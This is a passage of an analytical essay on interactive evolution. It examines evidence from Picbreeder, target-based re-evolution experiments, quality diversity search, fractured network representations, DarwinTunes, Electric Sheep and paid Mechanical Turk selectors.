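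In a 2015 interview with his university, UCF, Stanley went further, saying that almost all the interesting discoveries on the site came from people who were not trying to make them. This is plausible, but the archive records people's choices, not their reasons. Huizinga, Stanley and Clune (2017), in *The Emergence of Canalization and Evolvability in an Open-Ended, Interactive Evolutionary System*, acknowledge that users may form goals during a session. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025) more cautiously describes users as "often not fixated" on a particular image. None of these sources counts how many users had a target.

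Even a correct count would not show that aiming for a target does harm. Suppose 900 of every 1,000 sessions have no target and 100 do, and one in ten of each kind produces a good image. Then 90 of the 100 good images come from sessions without a target, even though having a target made no difference. Testing for harm requires comparing the success rates of sessions with and without a target, including the sessions that failed.

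The claim that stepping stones do not resemble what they lead to also needs qualifying, because an image can keep part of its ancestor's underlying structure even when the subject changes. The car kept the alien's two symmetrically placed round shapes. Huizinga and colleagues followed a single connection through another lineage. In an image called "Doorknob", it controlled the size and shape of a keyhole. In a descendant 61 generations later, it controlled the size of an object standing in a spotlight, and 35 generations after that, the size and shape of a standing man.

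Picbreeder's breeding tips encouraged users to exploit this. They suggest that binoculars could be a good start for a face because the circles can become eyes, and that a spaceship's wings could become a butterfly's. A user with a target, such as a face, may therefore do reasonably well by choosing images with useful shapes, even if they don't resemble the target. This is hard to reconcile with the line in Stanley's slides that "you can only find things by not looking for them".

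Secretan and colleagues write that new designs were typically small modifications of existing ones, and they show a sequence of eight faces in which each elaborates on the last. Earle and colleagues trace one car back through a frog, an eye and a face. Their diagram includes only published images, so the three apparent jumps may have been much more gradual across the unpublished generations in between.

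The ratings are the best evidence for the stepping-stone argument because they cover the whole site and do not depend on selected examples. The 763 top-rated images had an average of 0.37 top-rated children each, so about 280 of them were children of other top-rated images. Most of the remaining 480 or so descended from images that were not top-rated, and a rule that let only top-rated images breed would have eliminated those parents. Secretan and colleagues conclude that a site like this should keep everything.

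This evidence is also limited, because an image needed three ratings to qualify for the list and the average image received fewer than two. Many of the parents that missed the list may have been good pictures that hardly anybody had rated. The figures support keeping images that have not yet won approval, but they don't show that people disliked the ancestors of their favourites.

### What caught people's eyes

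The ten most common tags were face, eye, alien, creature, fish, bird, cool pattern, dog, animal and ghost. Nine of them name a face, part of one, or something that usually has one, so Picbreeder's users were probably drawn to faces. The networks' own bias cannot easily explain the creatures, because lineages bred from randomly chosen parents had symmetrical patterns but nothing recognisable.

However, the tags make the pattern look stronger than it is. The ten tags together cover only 14.2% of the images. People can tag only what they can name, and a face is much easier to name than an attractive arrangement of stripes. The site also suggested existing tags as users typed and turned the most frequent ones into browsing categories, so common tags were likely to become more common.

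Common descent also inflates the number of faces. Huizinga and colleagues found that an image called "Ghost Face Spooky" contained a node that drew a rough face, which they call a protoface. Many later images inherited it. In some lineages the node's face changed dramatically, while in others it stayed almost the same and the rest of the picture changed. A hundred faces with a common ancestor show that somebody liked the first one, that it produced good offspring, and that later users were willing to continue from it, but they are not a hundred independent pieces of evidence that users prefer faces.

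The front page gave an advantage to the images it displayed, which were the top-rated, the most branched, the best of the new ones and eight chosen at random. Huizinga and colleagues warn that an image kept there for a long time may have many more descendants than an equally good image that never appeared. The figures in the table also suggest that exposure mattered. Top-rated images had about four times as many top-rated children as images in general, which Secretan and colleagues take as a reason to promote top-rated images. But about four times as many users had branched from them, which gives 0.34 top-rated children per branching user, compared with 0.33 for all images. On this rough calculation, top-rated images did better because more people branched from them, and each person's attempt was no more likely to succeed.

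This exposure is a bias, but it is not gaming, because the extra clicks come from the image's place on the site rather than its features. If a ghostly face catches someone's attention and they enjoy it, the selection reflects their taste. It would be gaming if the same person had wanted an unusual picture but kept clicking on faces because they stood out among the thumbnails, though the archive would look the same in either case.

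The limits of choosing by appearance are clearer when the user wants a good parent as well as a good picture, because an image's appearance may not reflect how well it will breed. Huizinga and colleagues compare the spotlight image with one called "Dolphin". In the first, separate connections adjust the object, its shadow and the light. In the second, most connections disturb the eye, snout, head and water together. Someone who branched from "Dolphin" hoping for more dolphins could not have seen this in the picture, and its few descendants were generally poor.

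Over the whole archive, selection by eye seems to have very slightly favoured the networks that were better breeders. Huizinga and colleagues measured how modular and hierarchical each network was compared with networks grown from the same parent by random mutation. Both measures correlated with the number of published offspring, at 0.026 for modularity and 0.037 for hierarchy. With 9,585 networks, these correlations are statistically reliable, but each explains about 0.1% of the variation or less. Livestock breeders see a similar correlated response, except that here the trait that selectors couldn't see improved.

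Picbreeder had one written objective, for its users instead of their images. The site ranked users by how many of the images they had published in the past 120 days had become top-rated. This encouraged people to keep contributing, as its designers intended, but it also rewarded them for breeding whatever was already popular. Three friendly ratings would have been enough to get an image onto the top-rated list. Nobody has reported that users abused the ranking, and the ten who dominated the favourites may simply have been keen. But the ranking gave users a reason to choose images for other people's approval instead of their own interest, and the published choices do not show which motive guided them.

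### The missing comparisons

Nobody ran a version of Picbreeder in which similar people bred images alone or pooled their votes. Secretan and colleagues infer the benefit of branching from a comparison with the 10 to 20 generations that Takagi reported for other systems, whose users had different tasks and screens. The comparison is reasonable evidence that branching produces longer histories, since one person would be unlikely to match their length, but it is much weaker evidence that branching produces better pictures, because ratings depended little on length.

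The comparison with random selection is better supported. Earle and colleagues ran a program that built archives by making every choice at random, including which images to branch from and which to publish. They then used a model trained on pictures and text to find the image in each archive that was closest to each of 1,824 names of everyday things. The human archive scored 0.089 and the random ones averaged 0.080, with a standard error of 0.001. The scale has no everyday meaning, but the difference is too large to be chance, so human choices did make the images more recognisable. The test cannot separate the effect of people's taste from the effect of their sharing, because the random program also branched.

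The published statistics also leave out every session that a user abandoned, so they would not include de Vladar's failed attempt to breed a flower, which took more than two hundred clicks. If people with a definite target gave up more often, or published whatever they ended up with under another name, the archive would make it look as if most users were content to explore without a target, even if most had started with one. The server did keep every generation of the published sessions, so researchers could at least look for signs that a user changed plans, such as selecting face after face and then starting to select cars.

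The people who built Picbreeder also bred images on it. Their images seeded the site and make up 827 of the 7,500, or about 11%. Secretan and colleagues could not remove these images from the statistics because other users had branched from them. Their influence may be larger than their share, since early images have had the most time to leave descendants. The builders knew how the networks worked and what sort of picture to hope for. Stanley was one of them, so the car was discovered by an expert, though he was not looking for it.

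## Experiments that made Picbreeder images into targets

In 2011 Woolley and Stanley took six images from Picbreeder and tried to evolve them again, with a formula instead of a person choosing the parents. When an evolutionary program misses its target, its designers usually blame the algorithm or the way it encodes candidates. In this experiment, the algorithm and encoding had already produced all six images, so both were capable of producing them.

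### A score in place of the user

The experiment ran Picbreeder's code for building and mutating networks inside a public version of NEAT. Woolley and Stanley raised the population from 15 to 150 and made 20 runs for each target, each lasting up to 30,000 generations, or 4.5 million images. Unlike Picbreeder, these runs sorted networks into species. Huizinga and colleagues note that Picbreeder did without this protection because users chose the parents directly.

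The score compared each candidate with the target at a resolution of 128 × 128. It looked at the brightness of every pixel and at the change in brightness between neighbouring pixels. If one of these features had the value c in the candidate and t in the target, the difference counted as

d = 1 − e^(−5|c − t|)

The program averaged d over all the features to get an error, err, and the candidate's fitness was 1 − err². A perfect copy scored 1, and a run succeeded if it produced an image that scored above 0.75.

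Woolley and Stanley describe this threshold as an average error of 5.75%, but that figure leaves out the squaring in their printed formula. Under that formula, an image whose features were all off by about 14% would just reach the threshold. They inspected the images above the threshold and found them reasonable. The successes may therefore be fairly loose copies, and the failures were not due to a strict standard.

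To check that the score could guide a search, the researchers gave the program the correct network layout for the easiest target and let it evolve only the five connection weights. It succeeded in 19 of 20 runs, with a median of 135 generations. In the main experiment, the program had to find the layout as well.

| Target | Successful runs (of 20) | Mean generations when successful | Generations on Picbreeder | Functions and connections in the copies | Functions and connections in the original |
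|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 14 | 3,774 | 1 | 19.5 and 23.4 | 6 and 5 |
| Crescent | 11 | 3,500 | 12 | 20.3 and 26.4 | 7 and 7 |
| Eye | 1 | 4,840 | 12 | 18 and 24 | 10 and 16 |
| Warp | 0 | – | 5 | – | 9 and 12 |
| Butterfly | 0 | – | 90 | – | 25 and 75 |
| Skull | 0 | – | 74 | – | 23 and 57 |

Simple, a target that no one had bred, came from a randomly generated network with one hidden node and five connections, the size of the networks that start a Picbreeder session. Six runs still failed to match it. The number of generations a target took on Picbreeder also doesn't predict how hard it was to match. The Crescent and the Eye each took 12 generations, but 11 runs matched the Crescent and only one matched the Eye. The Warp took five generations, and no run matched it.

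### Two routes to the same eye

A single user bred the original Eye in one session, starting from a random population. The images from about the first seven generations look nothing like an eye, and the user seems to have kept them because they appealed in some other way. The eye emerged over the last few generations.

The one successful automated run took a very different route. Its intermediate images already resemble the Eye, and thousands of generations went into correcting them. Woolley and Stanley argue that a target encourages this kind of patching. A mutation that improves one small area raises the score, so the program keeps it, along with any node or connection it added. The copy ends up with more parts than the original because it has a separate fix for each area and no underlying plan.

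Part of this may come from their formula. Because d rises steeply and then levels off, the score favours images that are exact in some places and badly wrong in others. With two pixels, for example, the average d is 0.46 if one is exact and the other is off by 0.5, but 0.71, which is worse, if both are off by 0.25. Mean squared error would rank the two cases the other way round (0.125 against 0.0625), so a different score might have produced less patching.

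The Skull has a longer history, involving more than one user. Its ancestors at generations 12 to 49 include images that resemble a crescent, a doughnut and a dish. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, a 2025 paper by Akarsh Kumar, Jeff Clune, Lehman and Stanley, finds that left-right symmetry appeared in this lineage between generations 20 and 36, followed by a face with eyes and a mouth, before anything like a skull. Likeness to the Skull would have been a poor criterion for keeping the crescent, but it might have worked quite well from the face onwards.

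### Why the searches failed

These failures are examples of deception rather than gaming, because a perfect copy would have earned the highest score but the search didn't find one. No person was choosing images in this experiment or in the later attempts to copy Picbreeder images, so they can't show whether people choose images for the wrong reasons.

Woolley and Stanley expected critics to blame the score. They replied that a better score would rate the early ancestors even lower, which is convincing for scores that compare images pixel by pixel. But a program could also reward candidates that share general properties of the target, such as its symmetry. This would not require any information about the ancestors, because the symmetry is visible in the Skull itself. Woolley and Stanley did not try such a score, so their evidence does not establish their claim that no image comparison could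 work.

A more serious problem is that the researchers chose the targets in hindsight. Picbreeder's users had published thousands of images, and any of them could have become a target. If a second lottery draw fails to repeat the first, we don't conclude that wanting those numbers kept them from coming up. By 2010, the published sessions had shown users roughly 2.3 million images (7,500 sessions of about 20 generations, with 15 images in each). That is about half as many as in one full automated run, but the run had to produce one particular image, while any of thousands would have counted as a success for the users.

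To show that the target did harm, one would need to run the same program without it and count how often it produced the Skull, which would almost certainly be never. Woolley and Stanley accept much of this, granting that NEAT found the Skull only once and has shown no tendency to find it again. They reply that Picbreeder's real result is a steady supply of interesting images. That is a fair defence of Picbreeder, but it changes the claim, because finding something interesting would be easier than finding one particular thing even if targets did no harm.

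The objection has less force against the Simple target, which needed no more structure than a starting network. With the right layout fixed, 19 of 20 runs succeeded, but when the program could also add structure, only 14 of 20 did. The median successful run took 135 generations with the fixed layout and 965 when the program could add structure. Keeping every addition that slightly improved the match seems to have hurt the search. With so few runs, however, the gap in success rates could still be chance (Fisher's exact test, p ≈ 0.09), and the program with a fixed layout also had less to search for.

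The experiment also changed two things at once, adding a target and removing the person. People know what eyes look like and can see promise in an accidental shape. Woolley and Stanley answer that even a person would find it virtually impossible to breed the Skull again from scratch. If so, people have no special ability to steer towards a target. But this claim rests on experience with the site, not a controlled trial, and it doesn't address people's ability to recognise which accidents to keep. Programs that chose at random, also without a target, bred nothing recognisable.

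Woolley and Stanley show the final network from ten of the runs for each target. All sixty networks have between 15 and 34 connections, whether the original had 5 or 75, a pattern the paper does not discuss. The copies of the easy images were therefore larger than the originals, but the failed attempts at the Skull had at most 29 connections, compared with 57 in the original. Perhaps, once the match was fairly good, most new connections disturbed the whole picture and lowered the score, so the search discarded them. That would fit the argument about deception. The settings of the automated runs might also have limited growth. In either case, the claim that targets produce bloated networks applies only to the easier images.

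Stanley later put the conclusion more strongly, writing in his slides for a 2014 workshop on innovation that "Images cannot be re-evolved as targets". However, his own experiment had already produced the Crescent in 11 of 20 runs.

### Keeping the target and adding diversity

Gaier, Asteroth and Mouret (2019), in *Are quality diversity algorithms better at generating stepping stones than objective-based search?*, returned to the same task with a different kind of search. Gaier had met the problem in engineering when he used NEAT to evolve aerodynamic shapes, as he describes in his doctoral thesis, *Accelerating Evolutionary Design Exploration with Predictive and Generative Models* (2020). The program rarely got further than simple shapes such as a wedge, because the intermediate shapes that led to a teardrop or a wing had worse aerodynamics and it discarded them.

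Quality diversity algorithms are meant to prevent this by keeping many different kinds of candidate and looking for the best of each kind. Gaier and colleagues used MAP-Elites, which divides candidates into a grid by characteristics that the experimenter chooses, which for pictures might be symmetry and overall brightness. Each cell holds the highest-scoring candidate found for it so far. The program picks an occupant, mutates it, finds the child's cell, and keeps the child if that cell is empty or the child scores higher than the cell's current occupant.

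In this system, a picture of a dish that looks nothing like a skull can survive because it competes only with similar pictures in its own cell. If one of its descendants belongs in another cell and does well there, it can start a new lineage. Gaier and colleagues report that this approach "far outperforms" objective-based search in matching images that users had evolved.

This narrows the lesson of the 2011 experiment. The program still scores images against a written target, but it no longer requires every candidate to compete with every other on that score.

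We don't yet know how much of the improvement comes from diversity itself. *Can the Problem-Solving Benefits of Quality Diversity Be Obtained Without Explicit Diversity Maintenance?* (2023) points out that Gaier and colleagues compared MAP-Elites with a search for image similarity as a single objective, and that few studies compare such algorithms with multi-objective searches. A program that treated likeness in outline, shading and symmetry as separate objectives might also preserve useful ancestors. The grid also depends on someone knowing which characteristics will separate the right pictures.

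### Useful directions of variation

Woolley and Stanley counted the parts in their networks, while Huizinga and colleagues studied what the parts of Picbreeder's networks did, especially whether mutations changed the pictures in sensible ways. They were looking for canalization, a biological term for the process by which some kinds of variation become less likely and others more likely. For example, leg length varies a great deal between people, but a person's two legs nearly always match, so mutations seem to lengthen or shorten both together.

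They studied the spotlight image from the keyhole lineage and the 12 most-branched images on the site. For each connection in each image's network, they moved the weight from −3 to 3 in steps of 0.1 and noted what it seemed to control in the picture. All 13 networks had some connections with a clear and useful effect.

The wiring of the network that generates the spotlight image explains some of these effects. One group of connections shapes the object and its shadow together, and it feeds two smaller groups that adjust each separately. A different group controls the spotlight. A single mutation can therefore enlarge the object and its shadow together, as if the object cast the shadow, but no single connection changes the object and the spotlight without also changing the shadow.

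Deciding what a connection controls takes judgement, so Huizinga and colleagues paid people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to label the connections in the spotlight network. These workers did not know the hypothesis, and their labels were similar. The check covered only one network because it needed at least 30 labels per connection, which was too expensive to repeat.

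Huizinga and colleagues suspect that people produced this order by choosing images that had changed in interesting ways. A user may select an image if a mutation enlarges a whole keyhole, but will probably ignore one if the mutation alters only a few scattered pixels. An image-matching score may instead reward small local corrections. Over many generations, users' choices would favour networks in which one change affects a whole feature, while the score would favour networks that can adjust each area separately.

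The explanation is plausible, but the study had no comparison group of networks bred towards a target. Its sample also favours the hypothesis, because 12 of the 13 images were those with the most offspring, and an image that varies in useful ways is likely to have more. The disorderly "Dolphin" came from the same website and the same kind of selection, so human choice without a shared target doesn't guarantee an orderly network.

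Changing the objective may sometimes have the same effect as having none. Huizinga and colleagues describe an earlier simulation by Kouvaris and others of an abstract insect with front wings, hind wings and antennae. The simulation always had a written objective, but it switched between goals that called for different combinations of these parts. When it switched at the right rate, mutations came to turn whole wings or antennae on and off and stopped producing partial ones. Picbreeder could be an extreme case of a changing objective, since its users have different and shifting tastes.

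### The same picture, built differently

Kumar, Clune, Lehman and Stanley supplied a comparison with networks trained towards a target. They reproduced Picbreeder's Skull, Butterfly and Apple with gradient descent and then looked inside the copies. Their argument depends on the fact that two networks can draw the same picture in quite different ways, which a pair of invented formulas shows. Both draw bright spots for eyes at x = −0.5 and x = 0.5:

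A = e^(−36(|x| − 0.5)²)

B = e^(−36(x − 0.5)²) + e^(−36(x + 0.5)²)

The results of A and B differ by too little to see. At the centre of the face, for instance, A is 0.0001 and B is 0.0002. But changing 0.5 to 0.6 in A moves both eyes outwards, because A uses one description for both. B describes each eye separately, so a mutation can alter one without the other. Changing the first 0.5 in B, for example, moves only the right eye.

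The paper calls a network like B fractured because it splits one regularity into disconnected pieces. It calls a network entangled if changing one feature also changes others that should be independent, as when making an apple larger also changes its stem. The fractured entangled representation hypothesis is that training a network towards a fixed objective, typically by gradient descent, tends to produce both faults. The opposite is a unified factored representation, in which each regularity appears once and separate features have separate controls.

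Gradient descent got stuck in all three attempts to reproduce the Skull with its original network, starting from random weights. Kumar and colleagues therefore rewrote the network as a series of fully connected layers that could perform exactly the same calculation. They reset the weights of this version and trained it for 100,000 steps to reduce the squared error between its picture and the original. The resulting picture looks identical to the Skull, and the same method worked for the Butterfly and the Apple.

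They then drew the output of every hidden node as a separate picture. In the bred Skull, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and different nodes correspond to the overall shape, the eyes, the nose and the mouth. In the trained copy, the two sides do not become symmetrical until the final output. The 12 layers before it contain irregular patterns that happen to combine into a skull.

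Changing one weight in the bred Skull can open its mouth or make it wink, and changing one in the bred Apple swings the stem from side to side. In the trained copies, changing a weight usually smears or breaks the picture, or alters several features at once.

Kumar and colleagues also tested other explanations for the disorder. Training an ordinary network with one common function in every hidden node gave similarly disorderly results, so Picbreeder's unusual mixture of functions was not the cause. They then checked whether the order was spread across combinations of nodes, using principal component analysis, which finds the combinations that account for most of the variation. The trained Skull looked only slightly tidier. Changing weights in random combinations still distorted it, while the bred Skull kept its symmetry.

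Their training used squared error, which, unlike the 2011 score, does not especially reward images that are exact in patches. The patchwork still appeared, so Woolley and Stanley's formula is less likely to have been the whole cause of the patchwork in the 2011 results.

The evidence is striking, but readers must judge it by eye from pictures, with no numerical measure of how fractured a network is. Kumar and colleagues picked the examples of weight changes to show both kinds of network at their best, and they published the complete set so that others could check. They examined only three images, all notable successes from Picbreeder.

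The comparison also can't isolate the cause of the difference. The bred networks started small and grew, and people chose the parents. The trained ones had a fixed size, many more adjustable connections and a target. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that NEAT's gradual growth may explain part of the difference, but they think the absence of a target probably matters more. They cite the oversized networks that NEAT produced in 2011 when given a target. However, those networks were oversized only for the easy images, and size is a poor measure of fracture. A better test would examine networks that NEAT had successfully evolved to match the Skull, and the 2011 runs produced none.

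The researchers' larger concern is language models, which developers also train by gradient descent, but the evidence there is less direct. In three trials, GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI, correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers, but in three more it got the same numbers of chickens, ducks and geese wrong. This could mean that it had separate procedures for the two cases. GPT-4 answered both correctly, which might reflect a single procedure or just better coverage of the examples. The researchers cannot settle this as they did with the Skull, because nobody has bred an orderly language model with the same behaviour for comparison. They also allow that more varied training data might join the fractured pieces, and suggest training one network on two skulls, then four, then many more.

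A 2026 study by Earle and colleagues, including Kumar, comes closer to separating the causes. To recreate the conditions of the original site, they rebuilt Picbreeder with AI models as its users and gave the models no target image. They compared the resulting pictures and family trees but did not examine how the networks worked inside. Repeating the weight changes on those networks would show whether selection without a fixed target is enough to produce orderly networks, or whether human selectors are needed.

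## Public experiments with crowds as selectors

Picbreeder let every user breed a separate branch. Several other public projects had everyone steer a single population, so the program had to combine the choices of people who wanted different things. Pooling choices favours whatever people agree on, which may be quality but can also be a superficial trait such as bright colours.

### When votes cancel out

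The Living Image Project progressed slowly, partly because of its voting rules. It produced 25 generations from 8,346 votes in 14 months. Each generation took 300 votes, and nobody could cast more than 25 a day. Secretan and colleagues add that voters could not coordinate, which made it hard to evolve anything recognisable.

Pooling scores can cancel out strong but conflicting tastes. Suppose each voter scores an image as E + aF, where E is how eye-catching it is, F is how much more it resembles a face than a landscape, and a is 3 for voters who want faces and −3 for those who want landscapes. If E and F are independent and have equal variance, the subject accounts for 90% of the variance in any one voter's scores. But if the two camps are the same size, the average score is E, so the most eye-catching image wins even though every voter cared far more about the subject. Even with a 60–40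 split, the average is E + 0.6F, so how eye-catching an image is still counts for more than its subject.

The Living Image Project counted votes for favourites instead of averaging scores, but faces and landscapes still had to share one population.

If raters make independent mistakes, the average of five ratings has less than half the noise of a single rating. Pooling ratings can also help to bring out a real merit, such as clear speech from a hearing aid. It protects against individual carelessness, but not against a weakness that most selectors share.

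### Music without a composer

DarwinTunes, an online experiment run from Imperial College London, made much more progress with a shared population. Its main report, *Evolution of music by public choice* (MacCallum, Mauch and colleagues, 2012), describes how 6,931 listeners steered the evolution of short audio loops for 2,513 generations.

Each loop lasted eight seconds. According to Inside Science's *Evolution Produces Tasteful Tunes* (2012), the researchers fixed the length at four bars of four beats and used the Western twelve-tone scale. They built the sounds from sine waves because some people hate particular instruments, such as the accordion, and would have rated loops lower for using them. New Atlas' *Winners in sonic experiment prosper and evolve, losers become extinct* describes how the program bred a starting population from two random founders, over 100 generations without listeners.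 Visitors to the website then heard loops in random order and rated each on a five-point scale, from "I can't stand it" to "I love it", without seeing anyone else's ratings.

Whenever listeners had rated 20 loops, the program paired up the ten most popular. Each pair had four offspring, which combined random parts of both parents' code with a few mutations. The 20 offspring replaced all 20 rated loops in a population of 100.

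Over the whole experiment, DarwinTunes listeners gave 85,533 ratings to 50,480 loops. That is about 34 ratings per generation, roughly a tenth of what the Living Image Project required, which helps explain why DarwinTunes got through generations so much faster. Each loop received only 1.7 ratings on average, so although thousands of people took part, one or two of them usually decided whether a particular loop would breed. The experiment combined listeners' judgments mostly across generations, as different people rated a loop's descendants.

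The original ratings are a poor guide to whether the music improved, because people heard each loop among others from about the same generation and may have judged it against them. The researchers therefore asked listeners to rate 2,000 loops, picked at random from the whole history, without knowing which generation each came from. New Atlas compares this to how biologists test evolved bacteria against their ancestors. Average appeal rose quickly for the first 500 to 600 generations and then levelled off.

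The researchers also used music-analysis software to measure the clarity of the chords and the complexity of the rhythms. Both rose and levelled off at about the same time as appeal. In control populations that evolved without human selection, both were much lower by generation 100, so the program alone is unlikely to explain the improvement. Picbreeder's ratings are weaker evidence of improvement, because its users rated whatever they came across on the site.

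Robert MacCallum, who wrote the program, says in Imperial College London's *On the origin of music by means of natural selection* (2012) that the team already knew the program could make good music with one user. The experiment tested whether it could also do so with a crowd, not whether the crowd's music would be better.

### Why the music stopped improving

Scientific American's *How Listeners Shape the Evolution of Music* reports that the loops plateaued before reaching the combination of chord clarity and rhythmic complexity that the researchers estimated would be most appealing. This suggests that the loops had not become as good as eight-second loops can be.

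To find out what had gone wrong, MacCallum and his co-authors used the Price equation, which divides the change in a population's average into two parts:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(w Δz)/w̄

Here z is a trait of a loop, such as its appeal, w is the number of offspring it leaves, and Δz is the average z of its offspring minus its own z. Bars mark averages over the population. The first term measures selection, the tendency of loops with more of the trait to leave more offspring. The second measures how far offspring differ from their parents, and it is negative when good parents have worse offspring.

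Suppose four loops have appeals of 1, 2, 3 and 4, with an average of 2.5, and each offspring has one parent. Listeners choose the best two loops, which have two offspring each. These parents average 3.5, so the selection term is +1. If their offspring average 2.75, the second term is −0.75 and appeal rises by 0.25. If the offspring average only 2.5, the second term is −1 and appeal stops rising, even though the listeners chose just as well.

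DarwinTunes seems to have ended up close to this second case. MacCallum and colleagues attribute most of the stall to a decline in transmission fidelity. The parents that listeners chose were still better than average, but they no longer passed on enough of their advantage.

Because the Price equation is true by definition, it can locate the loss but cannot explain it. *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture*, an article on applying the equation to culture, describes it as requiring trait values for an ancestral and a descendant generation, and links showing which ancestors influenced which descendants. A breeding program can record those links exactly, but for music that people write, somebody would have to work out who influenced whom.

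MacCallum blames the way the program mixed its parents. The early loops were too simple for mixing to spoil much. As they became more complex, some owed their appeal to a melody and a bassline that worked well together, and random mixing could separate the two or give an offspring two basslines and no melody. The evolutionary biologist Chris Adami made a similar point in a published commentary. According to the BEACON Center's summary, clear chords and complex rhythms tended to occur together in the loops, and crossing the parents probably broke up the combination. Scientific American mentions another possibility, that mutation easily damages the structures that make music pleasant. The site later changed to mixing like with like, which would address the problem MacCallum describes but not the damage from mutation.

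When progress reached a plateau, the listeners could still tell better loops from worse ones, but the program wasted much of their effort. This matters for interactive evolution generally, because a plateau can easily look like a limit of human taste. The appeal of Picbreeder images also rose little after the early generations. A similar analysis might show why, since the server kept the ancestry of published images, but someone would first have to collect new ratings of images from every stage.

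### More pleasing than before

MacCallum told Inside Science that the loops the crowd had bred were more pleasing to Western listeners, but that "more pleasing is not the same as a Mahler symphony". His co-author Armand Leroi called them listenable and danceable, though not something to hear all night.

The breeding rule may have encouraged this mildness. Each loop in the top ten left about two offspring, whether the listener adored it or it only just made the cut. A loop that half of all listeners love and the other half hate would make the top ten about half the time, so on average it would only replace itself. A loop that 70% of listeners mildly prefer to its rivals would leave an average of 1.4 offspring. If those offspring inherited the same appeal, its lineage would grow by 40% per generation, while the divisive loop's lineage would stay the same size.

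The blind ratings would not reveal this drawback because, like the original ratings, they measured how much people liked eight seconds of sound. They confirm that selection improved listeners' first impressions. Leroi's comment about listening all night is only an aside, but it suggests a gap between a loop's immediate appeal and how well it holds up over long listening.

The crowd of listeners was also self-selected. Leroi suspected that the loops sounded like electronic dance music partly because "little ravers" were the sort of people who would visit the site.

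Sharon Levy, who teaches music literature at the Juilliard School, told Inside Science that very short segments leave out how composers arrange and transform their material over longer stretches, and that every participant had the same limited role. On Picbreeder, one enthusiast could pursue an idea for hundreds of generations. The average DarwinTunes listener gave 12 ratings, and anyone who tried to develop a tune could not protect it from the next listener.

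*Effect of psychological bias separates cultural from biological evolution* (Claidière, Kirby and Sperber, 2012) objects to treating the DarwinTunes experiment as a model of how real music changes. People who pass on a song also alter it, often in predictable ways. In earlier experiments by Kirby and others, artificial languages acquired basic properties of real language because each participant learned them imperfectly from the previous one, with nobody selecting the better versions. DarwinTunes shows that selection by listeners can produce pleasant loops from random changes, but not how much selection contributes when musicians make changes deliberately.

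### Bright colours and fast motion

Electric Sheep is a screen saver by the artist Scott Draves that shows evolving abstract animations, which he calls sheep. The computers running it share the work of drawing the sheep. In Vice's interview *Do Cyborgs Dream of Electric Sheep*, Draves explains that viewers can press the up arrow for a sheep they like or the down arrow for one they dislike. The sheep with the most votes then breed.

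Voters favoured what Draves calls "flashy-trashy" sheep, with very bright colours and fast motion. He named this the Las Vegas Effect and attributed it to voting, which he thought appealed to the lowest common denominator. This is his impression rather than a measurement, but the model of conflicting voters would predict the same result, because people may disagree about which shapes are beautiful while nearly all of them notice a bright, fast one.

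Voluntary voting may add to the effect. The screen saver works without any input, so someone who enjoys a slow, pale sheep for its ten seconds may never vote. A startling sheep is more likely to make a viewer press an arrow key. Anyone who relies on voluntary votes has this problem, including chatbot developers who put a thumbs-up button under each answer.

Whether the sheep's success counts as gaming the selectors depends on whose aims are considered. Viewers who wanted something lively to look at got it, but Draves wanted beauty and found the votes a poor measure of it. He therefore acted as a second selector, picking a few sheep that suited his own taste from the thousands the network had produced. He had these redrawn at high resolution and sold the edited results as limited editions.

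The voting record is also difficult to interpret because users could design sheep by hand and add them to the breeding population. *The Electric Sheep Screen-Saver* (Draves, 2005) analysed 11 weeks of operation and concluded that the system amplified its human contributors' creativity more than it optimised a fitness function. A person might therefore have designed a popular sheep's best features. This makes Electric Sheep weaker evidence than DarwinTunes of what a crowd can breed by selection alone, though hand design also gave skilled users the larger role that Levy found missing from the music experiment.

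### Selection for five cents

Volunteers come only if they enjoy the task. Lehman and Miikkulainen, in *Boosting Interactive Evolution using Human Computation Markets*, tried paying people instead. The 726 workers they hired through Mechanical Turk completed 2,300 tasks at five cents each, or $115 in all. In each task, a worker rated nine images from one to five for aesthetic appeal. Five workers rated each generation, and each run lasted ten generations, so selection cost $2.50 per run.

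In preliminary trials, averaging the workers' ratings worked badly because people disagreed about many of the interesting images, so averaging favoured mediocre ones that most workers found acceptable. Lehman and Miikkulainen therefore counted only each worker's highest-rated images and gave each image offspring in proportion to the number of workers who had rated it highest.

| Image | Ratings from five workers | Average | Workers who rated it highest |
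|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5, 5, 2, 1, 1 | 2.8 | 2 |
| B | 1, 1, 2, 5, 5 | 2.8 | 2 |
| C | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3.0 | 1 |

Averaging would rank C first, although four of the five workers strongly prefer something else. Counting favourites gives A and B twice as many offspring as C. The rule for combining votes can decide whether a crowd breeds mild images or divisive ones, even if nobody's taste changes. Changing the rule cannot have as large an effect as branching does on Picbreeder, because A and B still compete for nine places in the same population.

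The experiment compared runs that began with random images to runs that began with images from an earlier, automatic search. That search used a written measure of how rare each image's combination of features was, with symmetry and brightness among the features. In the runs with this head start, the workers' final choices were liked significantly more than the starting images and the final choices from the other runs. Separate workers gave these ratings, ten for each comparison. The automatic search seems to have spared people the most tedious part of the work, even though its formula would be a poor measure of beauty.

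Lehman and Miikkulainen also tested a deliberately boring task, arranging the same four pictures on a page. Workers rated the final layouts significantly higher than the first ones. However, every run started with the pictures bunched in the upper left corner, and each mutation moved one of them by a random amount, so the pictures would have tended to spread out even if nobody had been choosing. Without a control like the one in DarwinTunes, it is hard to know how much of the improvement came from the workers' choices.

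Every worker earned the same five cents, so the study cannot show whether higher pay would have made workers judge more carefully. The system could not check judgements of taste, and a worker who clicked at random would have finished faster for the same money. Lehman and Miikkulainen asked for a rating of every image partly to encourage more thought. Most workers had little chance to get tired, since 419 of the 620 who rated evolved images did only one task. But those 419 also never saw what became of their choices, which is one of the main reasons volunteers take care. Averaging across five raters can partly cancel out careless clicks, but not a shortcut that hurried workers share, such as rewarding high contrast.

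### Attention and use as votes

Some systems register a choice without asking for a rating. At *Galapagos* (1997), another museum exhibit by Karl Sims, visitors bred animated three-dimensional creatures. Secretan and colleagues describe the interface as similar to that of his earlier *Genetic Images*, where people chose a picture by standing in front of its screen. This was still a deliberate choice, and they class it as voting. But a visitor might also stand in front of a screen for other reasons, such as a creature's puzzling movements or a small crowd already gathered there.

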